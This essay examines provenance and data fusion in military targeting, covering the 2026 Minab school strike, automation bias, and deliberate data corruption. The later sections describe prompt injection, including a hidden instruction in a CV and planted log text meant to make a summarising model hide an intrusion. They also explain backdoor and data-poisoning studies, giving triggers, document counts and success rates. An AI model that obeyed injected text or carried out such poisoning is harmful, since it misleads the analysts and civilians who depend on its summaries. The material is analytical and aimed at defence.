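The two weights add up to one, so the method never counts more information than a weighted average of what its inputs contain. The same formulas apply in two or three dimensions, with matrices in place of A, B and C. Engineers normally choose ω to minimize the combined error.

Suppose a drone locates a vehicle to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and an aircraft on another heading locates it to within 100 metres east to west and 10 metres north to south. The variances are 100 and 10,000. If the errors are independent, 1/C = 0.0101 in each direction and the combined error is about 10 metres. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ halves 1/C, which raises the combined error to about 14 metres. That is still far smaller than 100 metres, and it does not understate the true error however the two sets of errors are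 related, provided that the error figures for each sensor were not too low to begin with.

A version for probabilities raises each likelihood ratio to a weight, again with the weights adding up to one. For the three reports of a launcher, it gives odds of 10 to 99, or about 9 percent. This is right if the reports all repeat one source, but it discards most of the evidence if they are independent. An armed force has to be this cautious when it doesn't know where its reports came from. Provenance, the record of where data came from, when someone collected it and what has happened to it since, can therefore be more useful than a fourth report.

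Language models that summarise a folder of documents apply no such rule unless someone builds it in. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* that models answering from retrieved documents tended to choose whichever claim appeared more often. The models also favoured documents that agreed with what they had learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) studied 13 models with downloadable weights. When documents conflicted, the models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference.

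*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models with web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

These experiments used public text, and the best models of late 2026 may well handle duplicates better. Telling a model to trace every claim to its first source would probably also help, but only where the documents name their sources. Intelligence reports often hide their sources to protect informants, so two reports may come from the same person without the reader or the model being able to tell.

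### Old records

A record can also be accurate when someone writes it and wrong by the time someone uses it. Suppose 3 percent of the sites on a list change use each year and nobody updates the list. The share of records still right after n years is 0.97 to the power of n, ignoring sites that change back. After ten years that is 74 percent, so about 26 percent are wrong.

Most of those errors would be harmless to civilians, because a barracks usually becomes a depot or an empty lot. In a list of 1,000 ten-year-old records, 263 would be out of date. If one in 20 of those sites had become a school, a clinic or something else that armies may not attack, the list would include 13 such sites. An inspector who checked 50 records at random would have about an even chance of missing all 13.

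Combining sources does not help with stale records if the sources all copied the same old entry. Ten databases that copied a label in 2013 will still agree in 2026, even if the label is out of date. A record's "last modified" date can also mislead, because correcting a spelling updates it even if nobody has checked the building. The relevant date is when somebody last observed the site.

### The strike on the school

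Shortly after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Teachers had been phoning parents to collect their children, and some parents were already at the gate.

There is no final count of the dead. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the number at 168, as AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes. Iranian authorities had earlier told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, a figure Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeats.

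President Trump first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible. The government has still not formally accepted responsibility. The closest it has come is testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* cites Bloomberg for this testimony.

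The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images analysed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* show that it had been walled off from the base since 2015, and had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. American records still listed it as a military site. One person told The Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while Bloomberg's sources said it was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

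The preliminary finding was that Central Command officers had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The DIA maintains the database of potential targets, in which each site has a number and an office responsible for keeping its entry current. A person who spoke to The Washington Post said the office responsible for this entry was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA itself. Nobody seems sure which it was, and that uncertainty is also a provenance failure.

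In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times uncovered the note, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays its account. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies on data typed in by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

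The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it came from about 2019 and should already have shown the play area, so its age alone can't explain the mistake. Either the label was older than the imagery or nobody compared the two carefully.

Reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which is based on interviews with former officials and people familiar with the campaign. Another optional procedure, target vetting, checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested either one for Minab.

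The more serious allegation came in July, when three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored, for "expediency", repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this led directly to the strike. If they are right, the people using the record knew it was old. The allegation rests on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon would tell CNN only that the investigation was continuing, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports.

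Time was short, partly because Trump chose to order an extensive assault in the last days of February. Sources told The Washington Post that planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the preceding weeks, and that the older targets may not have been vetted again.

### What Maven did

Maven's role is the most contested part of the story. Specialists usually designate a building as a target years in advance, and it may then go unreviewed until someone considers striking it. Planners then use Maven to generate target lists from the database, sometimes with the help of Claude, according to an official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. They can sort the lists by distance or by the probability of destroying the target.

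So the original error came before Maven. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably on an older list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was to blame. But Maven could still have passed the error on. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Whether Claude handled this entry is not public.

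The March reports mostly blamed people. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources blamed the intelligence staff who build target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented it. A scan of Iranian business listings also turned up the school.

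An AI system with current pictures and a web connection could have found the school. We can't infer much from that about Maven on 28 February, which had whatever sources and instructions its operators had given it. The ability to find the school online would not have protected it if nobody had set Maven up to look.

In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review who described old intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. The fullest free summary is Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven it took minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale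 or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab.

Erfan's headline is overstated. Bloomberg's sources listed AI as one of several causes, and the complaint was about people relying on it. Nobody has reported that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. In March, officials explained how a school came to be listed as a military site, for which people and an old database were responsible. The September account concerned why nobody noticed the error before the strike, and Maven is relevant to that question. The September account is not conclusive, since its sources are anonymous and may have reasons to blame a contractor's product or Hegseth's staff cuts. Still, they were involved in the review and had six months of evidence, while the March sources spoke within three weeks of the strike.

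Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The update suggests that the missing check was technically feasible. Erfan treats it as close to an admission, which is too strong, because companies improve products after accidents whether or not they caused them.

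Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office took part in these dozens of changes. The platform now draws on more public information about civilian activity near targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World. If it flags a school and nobody changes the official entry, the warning could go unheeded, as the analyst's 2019 note did.

### What investigators have concluded

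In findings published on 17 September, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. This is compatible with the stale-record explanation, because officers can aim precisely at a building they have misidentified. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission said the failure to identify the school went beyond negligence and that the United States had been reckless.

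Under the laws of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. CNN's report of ignored warnings therefore matters legally as well as technically, because an officer who dismisses a warning that a record is old is taking a risk with other people's lives, not just making a mistake out of ignorance. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In AP's account, neither offered another explanation for the strike.

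As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its own findings or announced a release date. A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial version in April, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. In a July letter released by Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026), Kaine asked Hegseth why the military still had the school down as a target when US intelligence had advised taking it off years earlier.

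The report could settle several points that now depend on anonymous sources: what the database entry said, who saw the warnings, whether anyone requested vetting, and what Maven displayed to the people who approved the target. The old record is already well established. The claims that warnings were ignored and that people relied too much on Maven are credible but still unconfirmed, and how much each of the three contributed remains unknown.

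### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions instead of checking for oneself. It leads people either to act on a wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Central Command personnel who reportedly expected Maven to flag bad intelligence would be an example of the second error. They could have made it without believing anything false about the school, just by assuming that a person or system had already checked.

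Medicine has better experiments on this than the armed forces have published. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the advice in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than real patients, but a 12-point difference is large for people trained to be careful.

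Experience only partly protects people from following a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers gave the correct assessment 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent.

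Targeting officers may have more or less reason than doctors to distrust a machine. They also have less chance to learn from their mistakes, because an officer who approves a strike on a building in another country may never find out what was inside it, while a doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right.

### Does human approval solve the problem?

Officials usually offer the reassurance that a person makes the decision. Cooper said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot. In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final call at Minab, but he offered no findings from the investigation. If both men are right, having a person decide did not prevent the strike on the school.

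The fusion rule helps explain why. Approval is another report, and it adds evidence only to the extent that the approver could have discovered the error. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong entries. An officer who checks each entry against the database it came from will find that they all match and approve the list with all 20 errors. An officer who checks a new satellite image and a public map, and catches 70 percent of the errors, will approve it with six. Albergotti's sources gave much the same account. They said that without comparing current and older photographs, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

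Reviewers may also have had too little time to check each target. No public source gives the number of people who reviewed targets on the first day. If there were 20, the size of the targeting cell in the Army's recent exercises, and each spent a twelve-hour shift doing nothing else, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of the 1,000 or so targets struck that day. In that time a reviewer could look at a photograph but not investigate anything puzzling in it. Much of the checking should have happened earlier, but CNN's sources said that commanders skipped it.

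Human review works best when the reviewers have different information and a different job from the people who built the target list. The US military had such reviewers in its civilian-harm specialists, who were supposed to look for schools, clinics and homes that target analysts may overlook when under pressure to find military sites. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, Hegseth's Pentagon cut these staff by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. None of them assessed the Minab site. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work. If that assistant relies on the same databases as the targeting staff, it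 will repeat the same mistakes.

Some targeting experts reasonably argue for more automation because people without AI also strike the wrong buildings. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, starts with an American attack on an Afghan medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, long before Maven was used to recommend targets. It seems right that software comparing every entry with a public map could have sent the Minab site to a person for review, and fatigue would not have affected it after hundreds of targets. Such a check would also bring in a new source instead of repeating the old one. But it would produce false alarms, which hurried officers can learn to dismiss, as they reportedly dismissed the warnings they already had.

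The need for speed is a weak excuse in this case because the target was a building, not a mobile launcher that may be gone in ten minutes. Commanders wanted to hit many fixed sites at once, before the Iranians could react, which is a reason to check the target list before the war starts. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

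A stricter rule for fixed sites would be simple to write. It would forbid a strike on a building unless somebody had looked at a recent image, recorded its date, and consulted at least one source that did not come from the target database. Central Command could test whether its reviewers follow the rule by slipping records it knows are outdated into practice target lists. It could run the exercise with Maven's new warnings on and then off, and count how many of the outdated records the reviewers stop.

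## Deliberate corruption of the data

The stale record at Minab was unintentional, but an adversary can also corrupt data on purpose, at four points between the scene being observed and the commander's screen. The table applies each attack to the road junction with the cement mixer.

| Attack | What the enemy might do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the sensor | Park a plywood launcher at the junction | A false detection in the database |
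| Planting a false report | Have an informant describe launchers that don't exist | The report, and every summary that repeats it |
| Prompt injection | Put instructions for an AI model into a message that the Americans will intercept | The message, which can mislead the model again whenever a search retrieves it |
| Data poisoning | Get doctored records into the data that engineers use for training | A model with altered weights |

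Armies used decoys and false reports to deceive people long before computers existed. Prompt injection is newer and exploits how language models process text, while data poisoning exploits how models learn.

### Decoys and false reports

A sensor records only a few properties of an object, such as its shape in a photograph or the timing of its radar pulses. An adversary can copy those properties cheaply, with a plywood decoy or a transmitter, so that the data show a launcher where there is none. A detector that labels the decoy a launcher is working as designed, so a better detector may not help. Camouflage has the opposite effect, making the detector miss a real launcher.

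Decoys also pass the checks that catch ordinary mistakes. In the earlier example of good conditions, a detector flagged 90 real launchers and 495 harmless vehicles. Suppose the enemy adds 300 decoys and the detector flags 270 of them. Analysts who look at the pictures might reject all 495 harmless vehicles but none of the decoys, which the enemy built to pass that inspection. Decoys would then account for three quarters of the remaining 360 alerts.

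Spoofing is the transmission of false signals. Ships broadcast their positions, and in June 2021 false broadcasts showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Harbour webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. Software that relied only on the broadcasts would have falsely reported a provocation.

False reports work best when several of them agree. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies invented an army in south-east England that was supposedly about to land near Calais. Dummy landing craft, scripted radio traffic and double agents supported the story. German intelligence could check its photographs against its intercepts and its informants, but the same deception planners were supplying false evidence to all three. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these sources, as if they were independent, would have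 made the Germans more confident of something false.

Language models make this kind of deception easier. One person can now use them to produce hundreds of consistent messages in different voices, and repetition can sway the models that summarise those messages.

### Instructions hidden in text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that calculation firmly separates the instructions from the text of the CV.

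Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and programmers learned to fix it by separating commands from data. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models. Developers can train models to give priority to the real instructions, or mark the outside text as data, but both only reduce the risk. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

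Much of intelligence work is reading text written by adversaries, and cyber logs are an obvious place for them to plant it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an attacker who has no password or access to the internal network but sends traffic to a public server. The server records some of that traffic in its log, and a language model later summarises the log for a security analyst. The attacker wants the model to call the intrusion harmless or leave it out of the summary. A misleading summary could delay the response even if the model can't take any action itself.

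The success rate per attack attempt can be low. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a 2026 report on a public competition, describes 464 people making 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at times, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

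Even at a 0.5 percent success rate, an enemy who made 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. The contestants, however, could test their attacks on the models, while a foreign army planting text in its own radio traffic would rarely learn whether it had worked. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that one injected instruction could spread through models that allied militaries train together.

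David C's main advice is to limit what a misled model can do. He recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A model reading an enemy officer's email could then summarize it, but couldn't search other secret files or send a message. The rule is awkward for Maven, whose purpose is to combine records from many sources, and it doesn't stop the summary from being wrong.

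### The 250-document study

In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a response of the attacker's choice. The model learns this pairing. Researchers call the result a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They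 scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce harmless gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, and the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

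A plausible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model any other response to it. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. An agency that adapts a commercial model to its own reports would also be fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset.

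The study's findings are narrower than the frequent summary that 250 documents can corrupt any AI model. A model with 13 billion weights is small by the standards of late 2026. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than, say, overlooking one type of vehicle in otherwise sensible reports. The team didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers do afterwards, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened a related backdoor. The researchers also put the documents into the data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside.

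### What the 2026 studies add

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They simulated the process without posting anything. About 3.4 percent of crawled pages had comments, 72 percent of the inserted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters:

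0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. That is a lot of work for one person but not for a state with automated accounts.

Whether a planted behaviour survives later training seems to depend on the behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a rival. After ordinary instruction training, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the larger ones less than 15 percent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with size. They planted a harmful action, set off by a trigger, in models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then trained them further on clean data, including safety training. With the more effective of two trigger types and 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest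 model took the action at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of prompts, compared with 13 percent for the smallest.

Later training on ordinary conversations probably overwrites a general preference, because the preference affects the answers that the training corrects. A backdoor has little effect on those answers unless its trigger appears. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models almost never took the harmful action without the trigger and scored about the same as clean models on tests of ability.

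With the other kind of trigger, success fell from 20 percent of prompts to 1.4 percent when the researchers cut the poison from 0.1 percent of the data to 2,500 documents. They ran each of these settings only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the attack nearly failed with ten times the well-known figure of 250 documents. The number of documents an attacker needs probably rises with the complexity of the behaviour.

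Adding clean data can make poisoning worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 that carried a white patch and a false label. The classifier then gave the false label to 9.8 percent of patched test digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent, because the classifier learned from them that the false label went with the patch and not with the shape of the digit. Language models of 4 and 8 billion weights showed similar effects. A security team that tests a suspicious batch by itself could therefore pass it as harmless, and the backdoor could then appear when engineers combine the batch with clean data.

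An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything needs a lot of bad data. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), general damage grows roughly as a power of the share of the data that is bad. Ordinary tests have a good chance of revealing such an attack.

### Who can write to an intelligence archive?

An intelligence archive is harder to poison than the web in some ways and easier in another. A foreign service can't edit the archive's records, see which ones engineers choose for training, or test the finished model. But the archive consists largely of things that people under surveillance said, wrote or built, and those people know that somebody is probably listening, so they can plant material for the agency to collect. Guards and passwords don't prevent this, because the agency brings the material in itself. An enemy could deliver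 a trigger the same way, in a message the model later processes, without having an account on the system.

No public experiment seems to have used a real intelligence archive, so the ratings below are judgements about which effect is stronger in each data stream.

| Data stream | What the adversary needs | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public sources | An internet connection | The adversary's ability to write |
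| Cyber logs | Contact with a server that keeps logs | The adversary's ability to write |
| Intercepted signals | A good guess about which channels the agency monitors | Restricted access, until the adversary identifies a channel |
| Human reports | A double agent whom the agency trusts | Restricted access for poisoning, deception for a single report |
| Imagery | Physical decoys in view at the right time | Restricted access for poisoning, deception for a single target |
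| Sensor readings | Equipment that imitates the real signal | Restricted access for poisoning, deception for a single target |

The most important difference is the number of false items involved. An adversary can post 250 social media messages in an afternoon, but one informant would need years to file 250 false reports and would attract attention. To misdirect a single strike, the adversary may need only one believable deception, however large the archive is. Decoys and false reports therefore look like the more immediate danger on the battlefield, while poisoning is a greater concern for models that train on public text or logs.

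### The case for separate military models

Khlaaf and West's criticism of military AI has an earlier companion about security. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that armed forces may need to keep their systems apart from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. (Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.)

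One argument against using commercial models in military or safety-critical systems is that the owner of such a system needs a record of everything that went into it, to show that nobody tampered with it. On this view, commercial models can't meet the requirement because developers train them on huge amounts of web text and on ratings by workers whom the military cannot trace. Outsiders can plant material in the text, and a hostile or careless worker can corrupt the ratings.

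Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that the military can't repair such a model afterwards, because attackers can bypass fine-tuning and guardrails. They say it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. They add that commercial models train on personal data, that outsiders can extract some of it by asking questions, and that an enemy could use it to find and target people. A military system built on a commercial model would inherit all these weaknesses. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate both military AI and personal data from commercial models. They also cite the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

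Work by Souly, Graf and Hu and their colleagues makes the premise about untraceable data look stronger now than it did in 2024. The claim about transferable attacks is too absolute. In the 2026 competition, some strategies worked across several families of models, but 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a Chinese model, failed on every closed model. The 17-fold gap between the best and worst models also suggests that a careful buyer can reduce the risk considerably.

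Training military models only on separate, vetted data would make them much less capable. Suppose an agency had 100 million vetted reports averaging 1,000 tokens. At the 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, those 100 billion tokens would suit a model of 5 billion weights. Vetted books and journals would help, but the leading commercial models are far larger. If the agency made up the difference with a web crawl, its model would again be exposed to poisoning. Distinguishing traceable from untraceable data is therefore more useful than distinguishing military from commercial models.

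A separate model would also be vulnerable to most of the attacks in this section. Adversaries could corrupt its data just as effectively with plywood launchers and double agents. It would still process enemy text without a firm boundary between instructions and data. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would remain inaccurate and that outsiders could still extract training data from their answers. Insiders could still plant hidden preferences in the model.

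The argument for small, traceable models is most convincing for narrow, dangerous tasks. A model that detects vehicles doesn't need to be trained on internet text, and Maven's engineers already train detectors on labelled images whose origin they can record. Keeping that model small and traceable has only minor drawbacks. Giving up a strong commercial model for drafting logistics plans has much greater drawbacks and prevents less harm.

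### Defences and their limits

In May 2025, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued guidance on these problems with the FBI and the cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance, *AI Data Security*, recommends a signed provenance log that people can add to but not rewrite. Such a log won't expose an informant as a double agent, but if the agent is discovered, staff can use it to find every report and training set that used the informant's claims.

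The guidance also recommends hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A signature shows who vouched for that version. Both protect well against tampering with an image between the drone and the database, but they can't reveal that a launcher in a correctly signed photograph is a plywood decoy.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) acknowledged this limit in March, when it updated its advice on AI supply chains with the NSA and agencies from six other countries. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's copy of the advice, notes that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they miss any changes made before publication. It recommends quarantining outside data for testing, which is sensible, though Clarke and colleagues' result means that the tests should include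 training on it together with the rest of the training data. It also says that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name an incident.

Cross-checks between data streams catch false data that signatures miss. Webcams in Odesa exposed false ship tracks because whoever faked the signals didn't control the cameras. The check fails if the same party controls both streams, as the Germans found in 1944. The NSA suggests that developers who use web data could trust a caption only when it appears on many sites. This makes an attack harder, but automated accounts can still repeat a false caption widely enough to pass the test.

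Held-back test sets are examples that engineers keep out of training and use only to check the result. The NSA wants them strictly separate from the training data. They expose general damage well, but a backdoor stays hidden unless the test happens to contain the trigger. There is a worse possibility if engineers pick the test set at random from the same corrupted archive. The enemy's false labels will then be in the answer key, and the model will score points for repeating them. A better test set would come from another collection team, with labels that somebody had confirmed on the ground. (Inspecting the model's internals is another way to look for a backdoor.)

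Two pieces of the NSA's advice need revising. The first is to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that mixing in far more clean data made little difference, and Clarke and colleagues found that it could backfire, though training on clean data after the poisoning does sometimes help. The second is that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from drift in the data, and abrupt ones from an attack. But a backdoor causes no change until its trigger appears, and the effects of an enemy slowly introducing decoys would look like drift.

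Agencies can also compare models trained on different data, as the New Zealand document recommends, and investigate when one disagrees with the others. This is expensive and fails if all the models share a bad source. The Pentagon already has access to several commercial models, so it could at least ask them all the same questions, but their developers probably crawled many of the same websites.

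Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues put more weight on controlling what a model does: restricting its permissions, screening its actions and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. These controls work for an agent that is about to run a command or send a file, but they do much less for a model that only writes summaries, because it needs no special permission to write a false sentence about a missile launcher. Someone has to check the summary against the original record.

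## Training models on classified material

When a model retrieves a secret report to answer a question, an officer can check the answer against the report. If the model learned from the report in training, the officer may have no source document to check. The agency also loses its normal control over who sees the secret, because withdrawing an analyst's permission to read the report doesn't change what the model has learned.

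### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Under the plans, as summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a commercial model would be trained on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the department would test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

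Nobody appears to have confirmed since then that a language model has trained on classified American material, but much of what such training requires now exists or has been ordered. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in May eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to deploy their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, allows agencies to use customised models where security or the mission rules out a commercial one. It also orders a roadmap for high-security AI computing sites, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to start exchanging data and models across "multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks.

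Companies are offering facilities and software for training models on classified material. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, plans to run its platform inside the sealed facilities where agencies handle secrets. Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia have gone further. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes running Nvidia's open models, whose weights anyone can download, on computers cut off from outside networks. SecurityBrief US reports that agencies can keep refining those models with new data and feedback from live operations. This is close to the plan from March, except that the agency trains the model and the AI company never needs to see the data.

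Contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit suggest, but do not establish, that AI companies train models on military data. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, among other purposes. The Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks. Refinement might mean training on military records, or only adjusting a model in response to complaints. A document described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) lists the "refinement" of "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security. The February 2026 contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked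 out its entire text.

Two other pieces of evidence are no stronger. In September Vincent described the models on Pentagon systems as "military-tuned" without specifying the data used to tune them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues write in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that developers have reportedly fine-tuned a model on department data. They cite Anthropic's announcement of its Pentagon agreement, in which the company promised prototypes fine-tuned on such data but didn't say that any of it was classified.

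### What training adds

The argument for the plan is that a model can't draw on information missing from its training data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that training on classified data could produce more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of. A commercial model's training data probably includes few recordings of a new Russian radar and little of the shorthand that intercept analysts use when writing to each other.

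Training is a poor way to teach a model isolated facts. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested a small model, Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about events that happened after its training ended. The model scored about 48 percent unaided. Fine-tuning on articles about the events raised the score to only 50 percent, or 59 percent with several paraphrases of each passage added. Retrieval raised it to about 88 percent. Larger models learn facts more efficiently, but it still seems sensible for an agency that wants correct answers about a recent convoy to give the model the relevant reports along with the question.

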